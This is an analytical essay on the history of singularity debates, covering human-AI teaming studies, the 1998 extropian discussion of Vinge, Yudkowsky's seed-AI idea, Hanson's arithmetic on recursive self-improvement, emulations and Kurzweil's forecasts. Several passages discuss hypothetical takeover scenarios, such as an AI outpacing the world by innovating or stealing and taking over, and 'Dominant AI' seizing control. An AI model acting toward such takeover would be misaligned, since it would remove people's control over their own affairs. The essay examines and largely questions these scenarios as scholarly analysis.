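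The amateurs' win suggests that people could still improve on the play of 2005's engines. It fits Engelbart's belief that method matters as much as tools or native ability. But it was one tournament with few games, and opponents did not all have the same hardware, so it cannot show how much of the advantage came from the people. Some advantage may have lasted another decade. Kevin Kelly (2016), in *The Inevitable*, reported that mixed teams won 53 games in a 2014 freestyle event and engines alone won 42, though those totals mean little without the number of games each side played.

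Engines have since become much stronger. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that had learned chess only by playing against itself, without any record of human games, beat Stockfish, then one of the best engines. The closest thing to a permanent freestyle tournament is correspondence chess, in which players have days to consider a move and may consult engines. At the highest level, nearly all games now end in draws. This does not measure the human contribution directly, because both sides have a person and an engine. A player can still decide which positions deserve more computer time, or choose an opening that makes a draw less likely. But any improvement people still make on the strongest engines is too small to show up reliably in results.

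### Combinations outside chess

Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, so people might keep an advantage for longer at other tasks. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) looked for such an advantage in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis that pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

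On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). It did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. Engelbart would have cared most about the comparison with people alone, which supports him. Vinge wanted the combination to outperform both partners, and on average it did not.

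The average combines gains and losses. Adding the AI improved results by 0.46 over people alone when the people were better to begin with, but adding a person worsened results by 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that people who are good at the task can also tell when to ignore the AI, while weaker people overrule it at the wrong times. Combinations of people and AI also did relatively better at creating content than at making decisions, but only about a tenth of the effect sizes came from creative tasks. All the experiments predate the AI systems of 2026, and many used simple classifiers.

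*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without an AI chatbot. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. This is a considerable gain from amplification, but the experiment did not test the AI alone.

Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison, in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home. Given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35 per cent,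 no better than people without them. The participants were not doctors, and the models date from 2024, so the gap may differ for experts or newer systems.

People and programs in these experiments communicated through a screen, a much looser connection than the intimate interface on Vinge's list. A closer connection might have solved part of the problem in the medical study, where people often left out details the chatbot needed. But they also failed to pick the right answer when the chatbot had suggested it. A faster link would not by itself enable a person to judge which suggestion to trust, which gets harder as the program becomes better than she is at the task.

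## The extropian debate of 1998

Vinge's essay listed several routes to the singularity but gave little argument about how fast any of them would go. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson tried to get Vinge and his critics to examine the idea closely, because he thought conversations about it rarely stayed on one subject long enough. He invited 34 people, including himself, to write comments, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed on the extropians' mailing list from 6 to 20 September. I. J. Good was invited but did not comment. Engelbart is not on the list of invitees.

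The commenters were self-selected, so the debate is a poor guide to how common each view was. A later reprint, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), also changes the balance of views because it keeps eight of the 13 commenters and leaves out Yudkowsky, who had made the most forceful case for a machine-driven singularity.

### Yudkowsky's slow loop and fast loop

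Yudkowsky described a singularity in two stages. In the slower stage, which he called "Horizon", technology makes some people more intelligent, and they produce better technology. It begins with the first person to exceed human ability in at least one area, and he thought it could last a generation. The faster stage, "Transcend", begins when someone writes a seed AI. The improvements then happen in software, and he thought the whole process could take a fraction of a second.

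His account therefore begins as human-driven and becomes machine-driven, but he did not think the human stage was necessary. He preferred to skip it because he expected Horizon to bring social upheaval and the threat of war fought with nanotechnology. Enhanced people were mainly a backup plan. He argued that they or "neurosurgically produced specialists" might be able to write a seed AI if ordinary programmers could not.

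A seed AI only has to be good at improving programs like itself. If it finds a way to do its work with half the computing power, it can use the other half to look for the next improvement, and a later version might design faster chips to run on. In a post to the list, Yudkowsky called a step that helps produce further steps a "supporting increment".

A seed AI has to keep getting better at *finding* improvements, which not every self-improving program does. An optimising compiler, for example, rewrites programs so that they run faster, and a programmer can apply it to itself. The compiler then runs faster, but it applies the same optimisations as before, so a second pass finds little or nothing new.

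Yudkowsky had no working example. He mentioned EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb, and said he would have put the chance of a singularity at 5 per cent when Lenat ran it. EURISKO did not set off runaway self-improvement, but one program on the computers of that period is weak evidence. Otherwise he relied heavily on his own judgement as a programmer, and nobody else on the list could check the resulting estimate. He thought that, given computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build an intelligence with superhuman technological and scientific abilities within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

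He was more careful about which route would come first. If the singularity came through neurological enhancement, Yudkowsky told Hanson, his description of a seed AI would be "totally irrelevant", however rational it had seemed. In another post on the same day, Yudkowsky listed the matters on which he thought the dispute depended:

- progress in computing
- how a seed AI's abilities would develop
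- the technology that enhanced minds could produce
- the neurotechnology needed to enhance people
- what cognitive science says about the results of enhancement
- how society would react

This makes the choice between machines and enhanced people a factual question about which technology matures first. However, the list includes no method for combining the answers, and nobody had measurements for most of the items.

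### More's Surge

Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive at some point, but he doubted what Vinge expected to happen next. He noticed that this reversed the usual objection, since most people who heard Vinge's argument doubted human-level AI and accepted the rest.

More pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, and that cognitive scientists have not used it to make themselves much more intelligent. He saw no reason why AIs of the same level should do better. A single AI might think faster than a single person, but people can divide a problem among a community of researchers. He thought speed would make no major difference without better ideas about intelligence.

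This is a good argument against assuming that superintelligence follows automatically. But the comparison is incomplete, because a program with access to its own code might be able to copy itself, change one part of the copy and test within hours whether it works better, which a cognitive scientist cannot do with her brain. Dividing the work also helps only where the parts can be done at the same time.

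His other argument was that the world outside the computer would slow a superintelligence down, because it would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower minds and organisations. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, and four of those are spent waiting for trial results, a mind that did all the other work instantly would still need four years. Drug development would become two and a half times as fast, which would be a large change but not a break in history.

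Max More also observed that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. A business run by machines might reorganise sooner than one run by people, but it would still have suppliers, customers and regulators who did not change as quickly.

More concluded that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with large gains in intelligence taking years, decades or even centuries. He thought the most likely cause was closer integration of people and machines, which could spread quickly to many people. He thought that one superintelligence, or a few, would make little difference to the whole economy. In More's merger account, the number of improved minds matters as much as how far the best of them has advanced.

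### Doubts about a single breaking point

The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what intelligent machines would take over. He defined a Dominant AI as one that takes control of every area where people consider their own dominance important. He argued that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee this, since very intelligent beings may neither want to dominate nor be able to, and he noted that "Feynman never ran for President." Bacteria and humans can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly occupy different niches. A Limited AI might likewise take a niche that people hardly use and leave them in charge elsewhere. Vinge found this plausible and suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, though he worried that second-rate ones might stay behind.

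Nielsen thought machines could drive progress in one field while people drove it in others. But Good's intelligence explosion requires very little dominance by machines. If a Limited AI's niche is designing better AIs, the explosion can begin there, even if people still run everything else.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three claims in Vinge's concept. "Verticality" is the claim that technological progress will be extremely fast, "Superintelligence" that minds beyond the human level will be created, and "Unpredictability" that it is impossible to know what comes afterwards. He did not think the three had to be true together, and he was least convinced by Unpredictability. Because people would create the superintelligences, which "might even be us", he thought people could influence their values, and that those values would largely determine what the world became.

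Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes Bostrom and Nielsen on what people could still predict. He gives a short proof that nobody can predict every decision of a superintelligence, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent. The proof covers particular decisions, so results may still be predictable. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win. People might therefore choose the aims of a process even if they could not follow its steps.

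Alexander Chislenko, another regular on the list, no longer believed in any single point at which development would speed up without limit. He thought people always watch whichever quantity is about to peak. They had plotted population until its growth slowed, then energy use, then expansion into space, and now computer memory and speed. He recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Chislenko also doubted that better hardware would be enough. If programmers can model a small insect today, he argued, a million times more memory and speed would give them "a lot of very fast insects". Anything better would, in his view, require new design methods, which would have to come from either slow humans or automatic evolution. Vinge replied that computing power deserves more attention than the earlier quantities because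 it plausibly leads to superhuman intelligence.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, asked whether new technology would spread fast enough to stop one group from leaving everyone else behind. That February the list had discussed a human-driven version of the problem, in which someone with good intelligence amplification could use it to earn money for better equipment and pull further and further ahead of a slightly less intelligent neighbour. Philip Witham replied that the market economy is a powerful equalising force, and gave personal computers as an example.

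Sandberg proposed equations, which Hanson quoted in a reply, in which each group's technology grows at the same underlying rate and some of it leaks to the other groups. If technology grows by 10 per cent a year and leakage closes 15 per cent of the gap between two groups each year, the gap shrinks by about 5 per cent a year. If leakage closes only 4 per cent, the gap grows by about 6 per cent a year. Even then, in the simplest version of the model, the gap shrinks as a proportion of the groups' total technology. A group can leave the others behind proportionally only if its own growth rate is higher.

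Sandberg had doubted in February that the equalising forces would be enough, but by September he gave them more weight. Swedes had called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, but a sizeable percentage of them now owned one. He also argued that as knowledge grows, a small group finds it harder to develop technology alone, because each project needs specialists from more fields. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was somewhere between a small nation's population and the entire world economy. If he was right, neither an enhanced elite nor a single laboratory could carry out a runaway without the rest of the world.

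### Hanson's objection, with numbers

Hanson's own comment was about the self-improvement loop. Some people, he wrote, imagine an engineer whose task is to redesign itself to be 1 per cent smarter. They assume that the task stays equally hard each time and that a smarter engineer finishes it faster. Under these assumptions, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time.

Hanson gave no figures, but the sum is easy to do. Let *T* be the time the first gain takes. The engineer is then 1.01 times as able, so the next gain takes *T*/1.01, the one after that *T*/1.01², and so on:

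*T*(1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + …) = 101*T*

If the first gain takes a week, infinitely many gains fit into 101 weeks, a little under two years.

If each gain is instead 1 per cent harder than the one before, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra ability, so every gain takes a week. Seventy gains of 1 per cent roughly double the engineer's ability, so it still grows exponentially, doubling about every 70 weeks, but never becomes infinite. If each gain is 2 per cent harder than the last, each takes about 1 per cent longer and growth slows. The three cases compare as follows.

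| Each gain, compared with the last | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard | 51*T* | 25*T* | 13*T* |
| 1 per cent harder | 70*T* | 70*T* | 70*T* |
| 2 per cent harder | 100*T* | 200*T* | 398*T* |

In the last case, each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before, so the engineer's ability rises by about the same amount every week. This improvement continues indefinitely, but it is too steady to be called an explosion.

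However, rising difficulty does not always prevent a runaway. If each gain is only half a per cent harder than the last, infinitely many gains still take only 202*T* in total. Whether a runaway occurs depends on whether difficulty grows more slowly than ability, and nobody in the debate had measured either for a mind that redesigns itself. Bostrom later called this kind of resistance to improvement "recalcitrance".

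Hanson expected further improvements to become harder because people make the easiest ones first. Students learn how to learn, but further schooling eventually becomes less valuable because schools teach the most useful concepts early. Factory workers also improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the previous century, which he attributed to better ways of thinking and teaching, but they had risen at a steady rate. Computers had been making engineers more effective for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' design tasks had also become harder.

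The IQ evidence is a weak test of the loop. Even if better teaching raised the scores, more intelligent pupils take a generation to become teachers, and few of them do. IQ scores also measure people relative to others who took the test, so a steady rise in points doesn't show whether research ability rose steadily.

Chip design is a better example because the loop is real. But Moore's law describes exponential growth, so it fits the middle row of the table better than the bottom one. Damien Sullivan, another of the commenters, argued on the list that engineers could not build current chips without the previous ones. Better tools may therefore have kept the doublings from slowing down. Engineers were also still doing part of the work, which alone could have kept the pace steady. The record of chip design is good evidence about tools for engineers, but much weaker evidence about programs that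 replace them.

Hanson also objected on economic grounds. Faster or better calculation makes some kinds of production cheaper, which gives the world a one-time jump in output but doesn't necessarily make output grow faster afterwards. He thought growth might speed up as the world economy gets larger, but that process had been going on for thousands of years and gave no reason to expect anything beyond the historical trend.

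On the list, Hanson took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up with processor speed, and he raised two objections. Progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney, the programmer who had discussed Vinge's novel with Yudkowsky, answered that there might be a threshold. Computers still had very little power compared with the world's brains, he argued, but within a few decades they would have most of the world's computing power. Hanson replied that even if total computer power was what mattered, and it kept growing at its current rate once it dominated the economy, output might double every two years. He was not sure that this was fast enough to fit Vinge's account.

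Hanson also returned to Yudkowsky's calculation in which computer power becomes infinite after a few years. He said that the human population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened to match. Yudkowsky conceded that he had meant the calculation as an illustration of positive feedback, and that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He still expected several sharp jumps from nanotechnology, quantum computing and self-optimising programs, though he claimed only an amateur's knowledge of the first two.

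### What Vinge conceded

Vinge replied briefly to the commenters and conceded several points. He described Bostrom's Verticality as just a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He still felt intuitively that superhumans would be unknowable, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. He could imagine a creature much like a human but with extraordinarily good "intuition" that coordinated huge amounts of information outside the creature's awareness. The part of the creature that made the decisions might not be much deeper than a person.

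He also described how the singularity might fail to happen. "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which he did not claim was true, is the idea that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Every doubling of that power then adds the same amount to what software can do, so exponential growth in hardware gives only linear progress. Large software projects would keep collapsing as their designers tried to exceed this limit.

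Vinge suggested judging which future was coming by how programmers built large systems. If they kept using conventional software engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods, he thought the singularity was more likely, and that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. Neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of writing out every rule, fit his description of the second approach fairly well. Their success shows that large systems need not depend on conventional programming, but not that they can improve themselves without limit.

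In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, Vinge ranked the possibilities by likelihood, though he called it "really foolish" to bet on them. He ranked a very hard takeoff through many small, distributed devices first. His second was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its machines as a single organism. Vinge thought amplification might be slow to develop but explosive once it arrived, and that it could come unnoticed out of research that did not seem relevant. Five years earlier he had called it the easier route to a singularity, but he now thought it less likely than distributed machines.

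By then Vinge had reduced his concept to the claims that superhuman intelligence seems achievable if technology keeps advancing for some years, and that it would bring kinds of progress qualitatively less understandable than those of the past. Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle". He complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that superhumans would bring big changes, and that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about speed.

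The complaint was largely fair. Vinge's case for speed still rested mainly on his analogy with evolution, but his cautious definition left room for every route on his list. A few days later Hanson also clarified that he had not said the singularity wouldn't happen, only that its supporters had neither explained what it was nor given a coherent argument for it.

### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for at the time. They now agreed that machine intelligence could transform the world, and disagreed mostly about where the improvement would take place. Yudkowsky thought one self-improving machine could overtake everyone else, while Hanson expected many machines, firms and people to improve together by trading with and copying from each other.

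Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a later summary of Hanson's side. In the scenario Hanson rejects, a small team finds a major innovation in AI software architecture, and the team's AI uses it to find several more. Within days to months, the AI becomes better at innovating or stealing than the rest of the world combined, and takes over. Hanson compares this scenario to a super-villain comic book plot.

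If the team begins with a millionth of the world's resources, it needs about 20 doublings to match everyone else. To do this in three months, it must double its resources relative to the rest of the world every four and a half days and keep competitors from copying whatever makes this possible.

Whether it could do so depends largely on whether intelligence comes mostly from a few deep insights or from a mass of useful detail. One team might find a few insights first and keep them secret, but it is unlikely to collect all the detail before others have much of it too. Yudkowsky's side pointed to human evolution, in which a modest change in the brain separated people from other apes and led to cities and spacecraft. Hanson thinks people succeeded mainly because they could share culture. He reads the same history as a whole society accumulating improvements, with no single mind racing ahead.

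Engelbart's laboratory also came up in 2008, because it had set out to use its own tools to make better ones. Hanson asked why it had not outpaced the rest of the world if such loops are powerful. Yudkowsky replied that the loop was too weak, since better tools improved only part of the work and left the researchers' brains unchanged. He made the same point about Intel's engineers in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, part of the same debate. Engelbart's case is therefore good evidence against runaway growth driven by people with better tools, but it does not test Yudkowsky's machine-driven version.

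In his summary, Hanson gives 15 reasons to doubt a local explosion. One is that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in 60 years of AI research. A reader commented that the works Hanson cites make a much weaker case than his assertions suggest, and Muehlhauser agreed. The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, is an awkward example for Hanson because nearly all large language models are based on it. But it also partly supports his doubts about a local explosion, because competitors adopted the design and no single team kept the advantage.

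Another reader, the engineer J. Storrs Hall, agreed that a sudden local explosion was unlikely and proposed a different feedback loop. Once AI visibly works, money and talent pour into it, the results improve, and more money follows, as happened in aviation after the Wright brothers demonstrated their aeroplane in France. People do the work and decide to invest, and the loop can accelerate progress well before any machine improves itself.

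When the debate came out as a free e-book, the economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2013), agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence would emerge gradually and in many places if one emerged at all. But he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible, and thought observation was a better guide to the world than imagining someone clever enough to make himself cleverer.

### Emulated people

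Hanson doubted that one machine would take over, but he expected machines to transform the economy. In his June 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that human-level machine intelligence could produce a singularity. In the published version, he expects a change "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, he called this a bit too bold and said his last draft had claimed only that the change *may* be just as dramatic.

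He thought the most likely way to get such machines was to copy people, and Econlib (2008) described brain emulation as his path to the singularity. Engineers would scan a human brain in enough detail to build a computer model of its cells, then run the model. A good enough model would behave as the original person would, even if nobody understood how intelligence works. Bostrom had suggested in 1998 that the first, weak superintelligences might be uploads of this kind if the software for AI proved very hard to write. Vinge thought uploading had the advantage of avoiding most people's arguments that AI is impossible. But an upload that was only faster would not have a greater mind than the person it came from.

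Hanson's "best shot" at explaining why growth might speed up, quoted in a post by Max Rasmussen, was that growth is limited by how fast the labour force can grow. He argued that uploads or AIs would remove this limit. It takes about 25 years to raise and train an engineer, but copying an emulated one takes only as long as building another computer. An emulated engineer running a thousand times faster than a brain would complete a 40-year career in about 15 days. Rasmussen replied that workers' ability to learn mattered more than their number, since the industrial countries held so much of the world's wealth with a small share of its population.

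Emulations are difficult to classify as either machine-driven or human-driven. Suppose the chip designer who might have received a better computer agrees to a brain scan instead, and her firm runs a thousand copies of her. The copies do the design work on computers, and the firm can start, stop or duplicate them like any other software, so the case resembles the one in which a program replaces her. But the copies also have her memories, her training and, at first, her aims. If they count as people, progress still comes from people, and there are more of them. Measurements of economic growth would be the same in either case, so they cannot be used to decide which label is right.

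The copies might also edit themselves. In his 1998 comment, Hanson expected spurts of growth from easy changes to uploaded minds, the "low-hanging fruit", but thought later changes would be harder to find. If each edit instead made the next one easier to find, the copies would improve themselves as Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to do, but starting from a human mind.

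## Kurzweil's merger of people and machines

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on text recognition, speech recognition and music synthesisers, expects people to merge with machines. Hanson's emulated engineers, by contrast, would begin as copies of people and then diverge from them. Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029, brains connected to computers in the 2030s and a singularity around 2045. He says that civilisation will still be human after the singularity.

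### Each technology helps to build the next

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolution speeds up because the methods produced by one stage help to create the next. For example, DNA gave living things a way to record what had worked, and computer-aided design lets engineers finish the next computer sooner. He treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution and expected the same acceleration in both.

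Progress in any single method follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat as the method nears its limit. Kurzweil argues that researchers then switch to another method, so that a series of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. He counted five methods in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He also plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought in 49 twentieth-century machines. That speed doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

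He explained the pattern with a small model. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to power:

*V* = *aW* and d*W*/d*t* = *bV*

Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *abW*, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then added *N*, the total spending on computers, which also grows exponentially. Knowledge now grows at the rate *bNV*, so its percentage growth rises along with spending. He calls the result a "double exponential".

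The equations leave out people and derive new knowledge from computing power, as if computers did the designing, although engineers did most of it in the years Kurzweil's data cover. Kurzweil (2004) does include people in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, where he writes that evolution created humans, humans created technology, and humans now work with that technology to create more. This affects the forecast because if each generation required a fixed amount of human thought, that would set a minimum doubling time, as it did for the chip designer.

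Kurzweil also applied the law to technical progress as a whole, whose rate he thought was doubling every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate in the year 2000. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000 years. It reaches 20,000 only if each whole decade is counted at its final rate. A bigger problem is that nobody has defined a year of progress, whereas engineers can measure calculations per second.

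### How he arrived at 2029 and 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil put the capacity of a human brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2020. For the software, he expected brain scanning to give researchers effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He expected engineers to use those findings to build human-level AI by the end of that decade.

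"Nanobots", robots the size of blood cells, would then enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to computers. The machine part of a person's intelligence would double in capability every year while the biological part stayed the same, so the machine part would predominate in the 2030s. Kurzweil called this merger "just the precursor" to the singularity, which would come when nonbiological intelligence, with access to its own design, improved itself so quickly that unenhanced people could not follow.

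He dated that event by comparing the computing capacity created each year with the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation, shown here for constant spending of a trillion dollars a year.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Capacity created each year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
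| Compared with all human brains | Equal | A billion times greater |

Both of Kurzweil's totals follow from these inputs. Ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each make 10²⁶, and a trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000. The world had about 6.5 billion people in 2005, but rounding up to ten billion makes little difference to a factor of a billion.

The 2045 date is harder to defend because it depends on the second exponential, Kurzweil's claim that doubling times keep getting shorter. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about 30 doublings, and he allowed roughly 13 years for them, or about five months each. At the rate he described for 2005, about one doubling a year, they would take until the early 2060s.

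The doubling times for computing power per dollar got longer. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil gave the doubling time as about sixteen months. He reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, whereas yearly doubling over 18 years would have given about 262,000 times as much. At sixteen months each, the 30 doublings needed for a billionfold increase take 40 years, which moves the billionfold threshold to the early 2070s.

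Kurzweil kept 2045 but changed what he expects to happen then. In the 2024 book, he predicts that during the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, to virtual neurons in the cloud. The machine part of their minds will soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 it will extend their minds "many millions-fold", which he now calls the singularity. Going from thousands to millions takes about ten doublings, or 13 years at the slower rate, so this smaller claim fits his date better than the original one did.

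AI Impacts also questioned why a billion times human capacity should bring a profound disruption when matching human capacity in the early 2030s would not. The disruption could come well before 2045 if capacity matters that much, but if software matters more, the comparison doesn't give a date.

### Whether the result would still be human

By Kurzweil's 2005 numbers, human brains would supply about a billionth of the total capacity in 2045, equivalent to three hundredths of a second of a year's thinking. The true share would be smaller, because the calculation counts only hardware made that year and most computers last longer. By his 2024 figure, brains would supply at most half a minute of a year's thinking.

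Kurzweil nevertheless expects civilisation to remain human. He argues that it is already a "human-machine civilization", and that the new forms of intelligence will derive from biological designs. In 2005 he also defined humans as the species that seeks to go beyond its limitations and succeeds. On this view, someone who extends her mind into the cloud is doing what people have always done, and the extension is as much a part of her as her brain is.

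Suppose the chip designer connects her brain to cloud computing with a thousand times its capacity, then thinks of a better chip layout. If the extension shares her memories and she experiences its ideas as her own, the idea is hers, and a person is still driving progress under the test of identity. The answer under the test of values depends on whether the enlarged mind still wants what she wanted, and a mind that is 99.9 per cent new might not. Under the test of workload, progress is machine-driven, since the cloud almost certainly did most of the work.

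The share of the work done by the brain and by the cloud is the best guide to what produces further progress. If the cloud fails, a chip designer whose brain is connected to it slows to the pace of an unaided brain, but if her brain stops contributing and the cloud can carry on, the designing continues at 99.9 per cent of its former speed. Her brain could be an exception if it does something the cloud cannot, such as deciding what the chips are for, just as a company director may do very little of her company's work and still choose its aims. People would then be in charge of the machines' work, but they would not be the source of it.

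Kurzweil would object to treating the cloud as something other than her. That is a reasonable position about identity, but his definition of "human" is too broad to support it, because descent alone cannot distinguish people merging with machines from machines replacing them. People would also have built Good's ultraintelligent machine, and it would also exceed their limitations, so its descendants could count as human even if nobody had merged with them.

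His account also allows for people who decline to merge with machines. In the 2001 essay, he expected superhuman intelligences to seem like "transcendent servants" to these people, and thought that satisfying their wishes would take only a trivial part of the available intelligence. People who didn't merge might live very well but would contribute almost nothing to further progress.

### Inevitability and human choice

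More and Kurzweil (2002), in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, discussed whether people could stop or slow the process. More still expected the "Surge" he had described in 1998, probably around the middle of the century. He thought it would take hard work, wisdom and some luck, and that biological warfare or a cultural revolt against change could prevent it. People had claimed since the Enlightenment that progress was inevitable, which made him wary of another such claim, especially one with a date.

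More still expected the slower parts of technology and society to hold back the faster ones. He now added that company projects to introduce customer-management software often failed, that fuel cells had gone decades without wide use, and that programming tools seemed to improve slowly.

Kurzweil answered that legal and cultural obstacles are like stones that a river flows around. He said that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely disturbed the long-term trends, and that restrictions on stem cell research had led scientists to look for other ways to make the cells they needed. He also observed that farmers who still ploughed with oxen had not slowed Intel down.

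Intel doesn't need anything from the farmers, so they don't slow it down. But it needs software, and Kurzweil estimated that software productivity doubled only about every six years, compared with every year for hardware. More's argument therefore applies to anything that technological acceleration depends on, such as programming or the approval of brain implants, while Kurzweil's applies to the rest.

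Kurzweil also told More that a small change in assumptions can turn a surge into a true mathematical singularity. Moravec had told him that separate inventions multiply each other's effects, so computing power might grow faster than knowledge. If power grows with the square of knowledge, both become infinite at a definite date. They agreed that Kurzweil's original assumption was too pessimistic, but had no measurement showing which formula was right.

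Max More also worried about people he called "Passive Singularitarians", who expected technology to save them and neglected their own responsibilities. He noticed that some advocates of longer life did not exercise or eat well. Kurzweil disliked this attitude too. That June, however, Yudkowsky (2002) complained in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that Kurzweil himself cared only about predicting the Singularity and met any suggestion of influencing it with "blank incomprehension".

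In 2005 Kurzweil compared technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour is predictable even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. The comparison works if the choices of firms and inventors are mostly independent and cancel out, but governments can restrict a whole industry at once, and companies can plan around a shared forecast. Kurzweil quoted and disagreed with Randy Isaac of IBM, who saw Moore's law as just "a set of industry expectations and goals". If Isaac was even partly right, the trend continued because people had decided to keep up with it.

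Kurzweil and More also disagreed about what to call the outcome. When More spoke of the "remaining human future", Kurzweil preferred to call the next period "post biological" rather than "post human". He said it could still have human values, then added that this was at least what people needed to strive for. So his claim that civilisation will remain human is both a forecast and a hope. By 2024 he was saying that a good outcome depended on meeting scientific, ethical and political challenges, and he warned that failure could threaten human survival.

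### Modis on the choice of milestones

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil's exponential trend as his proof that the singularity is inevitable, and presents his law of accelerating returns as a claim about the rate of progress itself. Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts from growth curves, criticized this use of trend lines in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). One of Kurzweil's charts shows milestones, from early life to the computer, arriving closer and closer together. Modis objected that such a chart depends on the choice of milestones, and that an S-curve could fit the data just as well as an exponential.

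The choice of events matters because people remember recent events in more detail. Someone who lists events from 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago finds gaps of 900, 90 and 9 years, and concludes that change is speeding up dramatically now. Someone who made a list the same way in 1900 would have concluded the same about their own time.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil had already answered the charge that he picked the events himself. He combined fifteen lists from different thinkers and reference works, and the acceleration appeared in the combined data. However, all fifteen list-makers might share a bias. His data on computer prices are much better evidence, since a machine's speed and cost don't depend on a historian's judgement, but they describe only computing, not progress in general.

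The S-curve objection is difficult to settle from past data because an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential in its early stages. If both start at 1 and initially double at the same rate, but the S-curve has a ceiling of a million, then after ten doublings the exponential has reached 1,024 and the S-curve 1,023. After twenty, the exponential has passed a million and the S-curve is only about halfway there. Kurzweil accepts that each method of computing follows an S-curve, but replies that a new method takes over when the old one slows, as had already happened several times. The disagreement is about whether another method will always be available, and it can't be resolved by fitting a curve to the earlier ones.

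Modis also criticised Kurzweil's talk of a "knee", the point where an exponential curve supposedly turns suddenly upwards. He was right, because a quantity that doubles every year does so at every point on the curve, and redrawing the graph on a different scale moves the apparent bend. Kurzweil used the term with More in 2002, and in 2024 he still wrote that the world had entered the "sharply steepening part" of the curve.

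### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves doubted that human-level software would arrive by 2045. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their idea of a "complexity brake", in which understanding the brain gets harder as researchers learn more, because closer study reveals more variation among its neurons. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they also argued that human-level software requires a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch, and that understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration in science.

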